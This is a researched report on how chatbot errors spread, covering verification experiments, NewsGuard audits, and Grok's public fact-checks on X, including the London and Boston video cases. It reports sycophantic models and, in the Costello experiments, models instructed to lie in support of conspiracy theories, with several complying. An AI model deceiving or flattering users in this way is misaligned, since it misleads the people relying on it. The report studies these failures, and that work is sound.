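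The comparison with farming is imperfect, because a chatbot doesn't give everyone identical answers. Many invented package names never recurred, reordering the options often changed GPT-4.1's answers, and sycophantic models adapt to each user's opinions. This variety makes it less likely that many users will get the same wrong answer, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate. It also gives users who compare answers a chance to notice that something is wrong.

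Models also agree when they are right, so agreement is still useful evidence. In Kohli's study, the majority answer was correct 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one disagreed. But nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement among one model's repeated answers can be a much worse guide. On Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed.

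Finally, a shared error can be easier to correct than many separate ones. A company that fixes a false answer in its chatbot fixes it for everyone who asks from then on. But if several companies' models have learned the same error, each company has to fix it separately, as Churilov points out about the package names that all five models invented. A good web page can sometimes correct several chatbots at once, as Full Fact's article on the fake Ryanair photograph did.

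## Do chatbots leave their users better or worse informed?

Even if a chatbot gives everyone the same false answer, the damage depends on how many people believe it. It also depends on where they would have looked instead, because search engines, newspapers and friends are sometimes wrong too.

### How often people check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people each saw a chatbot's answers to six similar questions. The researchers made three of the six answers wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. Chatbots sometimes name the mosquito, which kills far more people but doesn't eat them. Participants could question the chatbot, open a Google search with one click or use any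 other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

On a typical question, about 37% of participants opened no other page before answering. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The chatbot's answers came with links to sources, but participants rarely opened them. Those links made up 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited, or roughly 20 visits across nearly 1,200 answers. The search button may have drawn people away from the links, so the figure could be higher in normal use. Still, it is hard to reconcile with what people told the Reuters Institute, where a third said they consistently follow links in AI answers. Following a link also doesn't always confirm the claim. NPR cites research from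 Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

Participants relied heavily on the chatbot's answers. When it answered correctly, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high. Yazan and colleagues' statistical model implies that an average participant would accept a wrong answer about a third of the time from a neutral chatbot and about half the time from a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Both estimates are rough, but the difference is notable because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

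Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Each standard deviation of extra trust went with about 70% higher odds of a correct answer in the first case and about 30% lower odds in the second. Familiarity with the topic showed a similar pattern, with odds about 40% higher when the chatbot was right and about 36% lower when it was wrong. People who know a little about a subject may find a wrong answer more plausible, as in the mosquito example.

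Participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, much more often than people would normally experience. If it were right 95% of the time, trusting it would usually lead to the right answer, though the most trusting users would still be the least protected against the remaining errors.

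Visiting ordinary websites didn't make participants more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results. People who tended to consult a second AI tool did better, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so as a way to check answers. But individuals did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so people who consult several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

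A chatbot can reduce users' reliance on it by admitting doubt. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment with medical questions that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the model and more likely to answer correctly. According to Yazan and colleagues, however, participants with AI help in that experiment were less accurate overall than those without it.

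The warning also has to be easy to find. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot presented the story as a genuine magazine report and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

Researchers can also warn people before they use a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave people some protection against a model that tried to change their views. But a warning can also make people less receptive to good information, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with warnings about bias.

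### Can people recognise a false argument?

People would have less need to check what they read if they could recognise false arguments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and, in three of the experiments, allowed it to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

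| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first three rows come from experiments with 1,092, 814 and 818 people. The last three come from a fourth experiment, in which 1,272 people each talked to one of four models. When the researchers didn't require accuracy, these models could raise belief about as easily as they lowered it. But arguments against a theory produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

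Participants also liked the misleading model more. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them, and their trust in AI rose slightly more than it did among people whose model argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against those theories was challenging their judgement. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would therefore miss the harm and might count it as an improvement.

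Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote theories by about two-thirds, without clearly weakening its arguments against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model. Its remaining persuasive effect came largely from true facts selected or arranged misleadingly, which a fact-checker would struggle to flag.

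GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly resisted the researchers' instructions to promote the theories. It argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People's belief in them fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

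After the first experiment, the researchers told misled participants what had happened and gave them a second conversation rebutting the model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But ordinary chatbot users rarely get an immediate correction of the specific claims they heard.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they would be to share them. After the models argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the models argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, increases that could both be due to chance, and Gemini produced no clear change. Costello and colleagues suggest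 that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because posting something false can damage their reputation.

These experiments show that people often can't detect a false argument while they are reading it. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the models were instructed to persuade and the participants had no firm view beforehand. A chatbot that makes a factual error usually states it once, whereas these conversations contained about 35 claims each.

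### Chatbots and search engines on the same false stories

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which can also mislead them. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online to check false or misleading news articles became more likely to rate them as true.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one, such as whether the event had happened, and one worded as if it had. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and also examined the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

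The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search page failed if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard is generous to search engines. A search page with one accurate link and several false ones passes, but the user may click on a false one.

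AI summaries failed to debunk false stories more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's usually failed to when they appeared. Google doesn't let users turn its summaries off.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. The test was also small and only in English. But Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his field. He recommends asking the chatbot to recheck the evidence after its first answer, which he says usually produces a better one.

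### Why NewsGuard's audits look worse

NewsGuard's regular audits are less encouraging. NewsGuard (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Many of the earlier chatbots had avoided errors by not answering. As chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

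The share of correct answers therefore also rose, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. For every 100 questions, users got 17 more wrong answers and 14 more right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. When the chatbots gave an answer, it was false about 26% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

The choice of month also matters. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit, in July 2024. Later figures include those for June 2025 in *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) and those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

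| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Comparing July with July instead of August with August would show the rate of false answers falling by a third, from 30% to 20%. The rate swings because each audit uses only ten false claims, with three questions about each. If every chatbot repeated one of those claims in response to all three questions, that would add ten percentage points to the rate. The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

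The wording of the questions matters even more. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three types: neutral questions, leading questions that assume the false claim is true, and malicious questions meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. For an April 2026 audit of Le Chat, the chatbot from the French company Mistral, The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* gives a false-answer rate of 50% in English overall and 60% for leading questions. David Lacombled's *Misinformed AI* gives 80% for malicious ones. If all three figures describe the same English test, Le Chat repeated the falsehood in answer to only one of the ten neutral questions.

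NewsGuard's average gives equal weight to neutral, leading and malicious questions. If 90% of people's questions about these claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, Le Chat would repeat the falsehood about 15% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody knows the true proportions, but *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses real conversations, describes political use as overwhelmingly practical, with seeking information, writing and processing documents making up 89.5% of users' political messages. Most of these messages presumably had nothing to do with a false story then in circulation.

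NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the company's use of leading and malicious questions by saying that some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. It also argues that later tests give different results because fact-checks have appeared by then. That is a good reason to test early, when false claims do the most harm.

But early tests can find chatbot errors that careful readers would also make. In June 2025, six of 11 chatbots wrongly confirmed that flight data showed Chinese military aid flying to Iran. Talbot and Olson report that the British newspaper the *Telegraph* and a large Australian news site had also carried the claim. The same articles could easily have misled someone who used a search engine that week.

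NewsGuard sometimes counts refusals as failures, which makes its figures harder to compare. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which leave users uninformed but don't give them false beliefs.

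The company also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells its own AI answer service and advertises it on its NewsGuard AI page by stating that leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". That matches the August 2025 figure, the highest in the table above.

### What people learn from chatbots

Audits measure the answers chatbots give, not what people believe after reading them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, measured beliefs in trials with a total of 2,858 people. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Participants rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements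 again.

Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The AI Security Institute reports that this held for all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. This result is compatible with the one from Costello and colleagues because an instruction to be persuasive is different from an instruction to argue for a falsehood. A survey by the AI Security Institute team found that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

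American experiments found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or nothing while answering questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but Google users learned about as much and were about as confident.

A chatbot can inform people better than a conventional source if it has good material to draw on. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned voters to use either BallotBot or an ordinary digital voter guide. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. The chatbot also made information seem easier to find for voters who knew little to begin with.

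Some results are unfavourable, and an average gain can hide losses for some users. Jaidka and Furniturewala found in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap between men's and women's political knowledge. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of shopping research in which chatbot users tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong.

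The trials tested subjects that many good web pages cover, such as vaccine safety. They provide little evidence about how chatbots handle obscure or local facts, such as the registration deadlines that chatbots got wrong before the 2026 midterms. A wrong deadline could matter more to a voter than a small gain in general knowledge.

### Will chatbots pull people towards expert opinion?

Some researchers hope that chatbots will give the public a more accurate and more widely shared picture of the world. Accurate claims usually have more and better evidence, and a chatbot can present it patiently to someone who would never read a scientific review. Costello and colleagues make this argument, citing earlier studies in which conversations with models reduced both belief in conspiracy theories and scepticism about climate change and vaccines. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT also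 moved people towards the consensus among economists.

Chatbots can also do some of the checking that users skip. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Caulfield has seen chatbots find and summarise the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. An English speaker using an ordinary search engine would probably have missed it.

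The opposing argument is that the same abilities make a chatbot more convincing when it is wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in experiments with UK adults, conversations with a chatbot were more persuasive than written messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when they were less accurate. Some of these users trusted the chatbot because its answers "sounded reasonable".

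Users also can't see how a chatbot selected its evidence. A search page shows several sources side by side, while a chatbot gives one account without showing the evidence it left out. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the outcome depended mainly on the developer's safeguards and the researchers' instructions, which participants couldn't see. Whether chatbots pull people towards expert opinion therefore depends on decisions that a few companies make and can reverse.

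On well-documented subjects, the evidence favours the optimists, since chatbots taught people about as much as search did and usually resisted foreign propaganda. But all of these comparisons used averages, which can't show whether people make the same mistakes. If 1,000 people in a town look up the answers to ten questions in many unrelated sources, each wrong 10% of the time, about 100 people will be wrong on each question and the average score will be about 90%. If they all use one chatbot that is right on nine questions and wrong on the tenth, the average score will also be 90%, but nobody will know the right answer to the tenth question, so nobody can correct a neighbour.

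## How does a chatbot's false answer pass from person to person?

A false answer can also reach people who never asked a chatbot, because users repeat it. Two days after Grok misdated the Metropolitan Police's footage in September 2025, one post making the same false claim had more than two million views.

Onward sharing has five main routes:

- A chatbot can answer in public. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post, and its reply appears in the thread.
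- A user can post a screenshot of an answer as evidence. The screenshot stays the same even if the chatbot later gives a different answer.
- A user can forward an answer to a private group, such as a family chat, where only members see it.
- A journalist can repeat the answer in a news article, or make it better known by debunking it.
- A politician can repeat the claim to a large following, with or without saying where it came from.

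Screenshots and quotations can spread any chatbot's answer to people who didn't use the chatbot. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a dispute over genuine photographs in which one X user cited a screenshot of Grok's reply as proof that another had posted fakes. An influencer, Melissa O'Connor, cited a ChatGPT analysis that wrongly dated the pictures to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, which spread the error to her followers.

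### Why most of the evidence comes from X

Most companies keep conversations with their chatbots private, so researchers can't see the answers or follow what users do with them. But X has let people question Grok in public threads since March 2025, so researchers can collect the question, the reply, the time of each and the number of views.

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 questions and replies from the first 12 weeks. About 80% of the questions replied to existing posts on X. Users wanted information in 36.6% of cases and asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%. Just over half of the questions were in languages other than English.

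Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the median reply had no likes, reposts or responses, so most wrong replies probably misled at most a few people. A false answer spreads widely only when someone with a larger audience shares it, as happened in London and Boston in the autumn of 2025.

### The Metropolitan Police video

On 13 September 2025, the far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson held a rally in London called Unite the Kingdom. At 3.02 p.m., the Metropolitan Police posted a video of protesters clashing with officers near Whitehall. Graham (2025), in *Video posted by police was from Unite the Kingdom protest in 2025*, used flight records to place the police helicopter above the scene at about 2.49 p.m.

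By the next morning, a user had asked Grok when and where the footage was filmed. Grok answered that it seemed to show a protest against Covid lockdowns in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. According to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, Grok also described signs reading "NO NEW NORMAL", which don't appear in the video.

On Sunday, Allison Pearson, a columnist for the *Telegraph*, shared Grok's false answer. The Guardian's *Musk’s Grok AI bot falsely suggests police misrepresented footage of far-right rally* (2025) quotes her as writing "This was my suspicion" and asking whether the force had passed off old footage as new. The police replied that morning with the correct time and place and a labelled comparison of the location.

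By 12.21 p.m. on Monday, BBC Verify had found hundreds of posts making the false claim. The most popular had over two million views, while the police rebuttal had fewer than 100,000. Views are only a rough measure of influence, since some people who saw the claim will have rejected it and others will have learned the truth from news coverage.

Pearson's post suggests that some people already doubted the video before they saw Grok's answer. Grok gave them an exact date and a named square, which look more like findings than a suspicion does. Checking the answer took much longer than producing it. Graham compared satellite images, shadows, flight data and other people's videos, and noticed that the footage lacked hoardings that had stood on the street in 2020. The article describing these checks appeared on Wednesday, four days after the rally.

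### The Boston protest video

A month later, Grok made a similar mistake, apparently because another AI system had made it first. The error began in Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's proposals, and a note appears publicly only if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. In September 2025, X also began accepting proposals from AI programs, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception.

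On 18 October, opponents of Donald Trump held "No Kings" protests across the United States. MSNBC showed a large crowd on Boston Common, and claims soon spread that the footage was from 2017. BBC Verify traced how the claim spread. In the PolitiFact article *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) confirmed when the footage aired. *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (Thompson, 2025) reproduced the false note about the footage, and *Birdwatch Note Rating* (Birdwatch Archive, 2025) preserves a rating of an accurate note.

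| Time in Boston | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October, 11.15 a.m. | A local station shows the crowd live from the air | Thompson |
| 11.35 a.m. | MSNBC airs similar footage, which users later post on X | Jacobson and Tuquero |
| Probably later that day | An AI program proposes a note dating the video to 2017 | BBC Verify |
| After the false note | Grok repeats the note's claim in several replies | BBC Verify |
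| About 10 p.m. | Someone proposes an accurate note with links to other footage | Birdwatch Archive |
| 19 October, about 10.15 a.m. | The account Patriot Oasis posts the false note and accuses MSNBC of fraud | Thompson |
| 19 October | Senator Ted Cruz accuses Democrats of sharing a 2017 video | Jacobson and Tuquero |
| 20 October, 6.16 a.m. | BBC Verify reports that the claim is false | BBC Verify |
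| By 21 October | Cruz's post is no longer on his account | PolitiFact |

X's identification numbers encode creation times, so they show approximately when the accurate note and the Patriot Oasis post were created. The false note began "This video is from a 2017 Boston protest, not today's No Kings rally", so the AI program probably proposed it on the day of the protest.

The false note listed three links, and none supported the date. BBC Verify concluded that Grok appeared to have taken the claim from the note. Influencers who supported Trump then shared screenshots of the note and of Grok's replies as evidence that protesters were exaggerating the size of the crowd. To their followers, the two AI systems seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently.

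Human raters hadn't approved the false note, and the screenshot that Patriot Oasis posted included the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". X's rule kept the note from appearing under the video, but people could still copy it, and Grok could still use it as a source.

The evidence doesn't show where Cruz got the claim. He reshared a post by Senator Elizabeth Warren that contained the real footage, and asked, "Why are Dems dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". His office didn't answer PolitiFact's questions. He may have seen Grok's reply, the false note or another person's post.

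Grok eventually corrected its claim and began citing BBC Verify after a member of the team posted on X. Earlier in the year, during protests in Los Angeles, Cruz had shared a video of violence, and Grok replied that the footage was probably from May 2020, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Different answers to the same question

Grok also gave many users the correct date for the London video, according to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025). Users who wanted to accuse the police could share one of the wrong replies and ignore the correct ones.

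DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* shows how much Grok's answers can vary. In June 2025, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented the airport as Tel Aviv's, and challenged people to check the video with Grok. The video drew 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

At first, 31% of Grok's replies about a video confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and denied it within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that wasn't in the video.

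Grok's replies improved when a Community Note appeared under the video. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2.39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2.40. It cited the note 67 times to call the video fake, although some later replies still treated the footage as real. Grok also relied on a note in the Boston case, but its answer was wrong because that note, which raters hadn't approved, was false.

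DFRLab also examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and on that subject Grok consistently answered that it couldn't verify the claim.

Scattered errors don't give everyone the same false belief in private conversations, but in public one user can choose a wrong answer and show it to everyone else. If each reply has a probability p of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n replies is

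1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot got 1% of its answers wrong, 312 replies would have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Even a chatbot that is almost always right can therefore give a false answer to anyone looking for one to screenshot.

### How accurate are Grok's fact-checks?

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity's similar account on X between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

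When Grok and Perplexity assessed the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one chatbot rated the post true and the other false. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also assessed, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

Grok was not necessarily wrong about 45.5% of the posts, because fact-checkers also disagree with each other. Suppose two fact-checkers agree on 64 posts out of 100. A chatbot can match both on those 64 but only one on each of the other 36, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 82%, however accurate it is. The human figure is the fairer standard, and Grok's public account fell 9.5 percentage points short of it. Versions of Grok that software developers can use directly did better and didn't differ significantly from the human figure.

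The gap is smaller in a September 2026 revision of the paper, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Both versions of the paper tested models that X has since replaced.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether the chatbots' fact-checks change people's minds. On average, reading a check made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to it. Naming Perplexity produced no such split, possibly because fewer people associate it with a politically prominent owner.

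The experiment shows that people take these checks seriously, which helps if the checks are right. But a wrong check may also persuade them, as misleading arguments did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

### Speed, coverage and Community Notes

Wack and Warren examined a random tenth of the public requests for Grok to verify a post in January and February 2026. They identified the requests by phrases such as "is this true" and collected 47,899, which implies about 480,000 in the two months. After they removed deleted posts and replies within conversations, 29,294 questioned posts remained.

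Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. When the researchers checked months later, 84.4% of the same 29,294 posts had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one that ordinary users could see. Half of the visible notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

A delay of several hours matters on a site where people share news within minutes. In 2025, Bobek and colleagues similarly found that users had consulted Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a visible note before that note appeared. Grok was therefore the first or only check available for many posts.

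Community Notes also can't confirm that a post is accurate. Contributors can write a note saying so, but X never shows it under the post, however highly people rate it. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. This matters because people often doubt things that are true. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. A note confirming the Boston footage couldn't have appeared under Warren's post, although an accurate note could have appeared under the Patriot Oasis post accusing MSNBC of fraud.

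The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's verdicts. As a check, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This suggests Grok wasn't answering at random, though two models can make the same mistake.

Grok's answers are also hard for readers to check. Only 30.4% named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. Someone who sees a screenshot of an unsourced answer would have to research the claim from scratch to check it.

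Grok may also weaken Community Notes, which it uses for evidence. A study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a visible note. But if volunteers leave because Grok seems to have done the job already, Grok will have fewer human corrections to draw on.

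AI programs are taking over some of those volunteers' work. By January 2026, the programs were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful, up from 11% in December. A later article, linked from Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, reports that eight bots write half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

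Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that AI writers add to people's work without displacing their authority, because human raters still decide which notes appear. This review safeguards readers who see only approved notes, but it didn't protect Grok's users in Boston, because Grok repeated a proposal that no panel of raters had approved.

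### Do fast checks do more good than harm?

The best case for Grok is a busy news event that human fact-checkers have already covered. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted Grok's references to Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the war, 147 times on its first day and 214 on its second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages.

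Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff. Some posts claimed that genuine images of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeated Factnameh's findings to people unlikely to read a Persian website. The count includes only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so it doesn't show how often Grok was right during the war. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material.

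Grok did worst on pictures and videos of recent events. It had little to compare with new footage, so it could easily mistake a scene for a similar-looking older event. This problem continued into 2026. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also repeatedly misidentified a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated.

However, Wack and Warren classified only 5% of the requests Grok answered as disputes over whether an image, video or recording was authentic. Nearly 90% concerned the truth of a stated claim, which Grok can more often check against published sources. The cases journalists have reconstructed therefore probably make Grok seem less accurate than it usually is.

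Some chatbot replies reach far more people than others, so a count of right and wrong replies doesn't show how often people see false ones. In an invented example, Grok gives 1,000 replies, 900 right and 100 wrong, and 44 people see each one. The right replies get 39,600 views and the wrong ones 4,400. If an influencer then shows one of the wrong replies to two million people, the wrong replies get about 50 times as many views as the right ones.

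Correct replies can also go viral, and Costello and colleagues' experiment with mock posts suggests that people may be more willing to share them than wrong ones. The studies of Grok don't measure whether wrong replies spread further than correct ones, which is the most important question. Bobek and colleagues counted views without judging accuracy, and Renault and colleagues judged accuracy on too few posts to trace how far each reply spread.

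Based on current evidence, Grok's quick checks are probably useful for claims that reliable sources have already covered, but they are a poor basis for accusing someone of faking a video filmed an hour ago. Users can reduce the risk of a false accusation by waiting for a source that identifies where and when the video was filmed, but people eager to share an accusation have little reason to wait.

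### Private groups and conversations

Researchers know far less about what happens to a chatbot's answer when someone forwards it to a private group or repeats it to a friend. They can't collect messages from private chats the way they collect posts from X, and a spoken claim usually leaves no record. By the time the claim reaches a third person, nobody may remember that it came from a chatbot.

Exchanges with Grok on X are a poor guide to private chatbot use. Politics was the most common subject of the exchanges Bobek and colleagues studied, appearing in 38% of them, while many private questions are about health, work or local services. People who question Grok in public also expect other people to read the answers, unlike someone with an embarrassing medical question.

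Private sharing could make errors harder or easier to correct. A parent might believe a screenshot from another parent more readily than one from a stranger, and no outside fact-checker would see it. People may also be less careful in private, because a mistake there is less embarrassing than one on a public account. But a group may include a nurse or council worker who knows the right answer and can reply at once.

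The average number of new people each user tells determines whether a false answer keeps spreading after the company has fixed the chatbot. This figure is missing, and researchers can't estimate it for a family chat or a workplace from posts on X.

Public agencies are also less likely to notice errors that spread in private. The Metropolitan Police could reply to Pearson because she had posted Grok's answer publicly. If a parent forwards a chatbot's wrong opening hours for a vaccination clinic to a school group, the clinic may not learn of the error until families arrive and find it closed.

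## What do mathematical models and simulations say about the spread?

Simple arithmetic shows how much the reach of a chatbot's false answer depends on the number of other people each believer convinces.

### A count for one town

Take a town of 1,000,000 people, with invented figures throughout. Five per cent of them (50,000) ask a chatbot the same question, 6% of those who ask (3,000) get the same false answer, and half of those (1,500) believe it. If each believer convinces 0.4 other people on average, the first 1,500 convince 600, who convince 240, who convince 96, and so on. The total is

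1,500 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 1,500 / (1 − 0.4) = 2,500

Halving the chatbot's error rate halves both the number of first believers and the number of people they convince, so the total falls to 1,250. Halving sharing still leaves 1,500 first believers, so the total falls only to 1,875. But if every three believers convince more than two other people on average, halving sharing prevents more false beliefs than halving the error rate.

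| New believers per believer | Total believers | Total with half the error rate | Total with half the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,667 | 833 | 1,579 |
| 0.4 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,875 |
| 0.8 | 7,500 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| 0.95 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2,857 |

If each believer convinces more than one other person on average, the total number of believers in the model grows without limit. At an average of 1.2, the first 1,500 believers convince 1,800 people, who convince another 2,160. Fixing the chatbot stops it from misleading anyone new, but the people who already believe the claim go on telling others.

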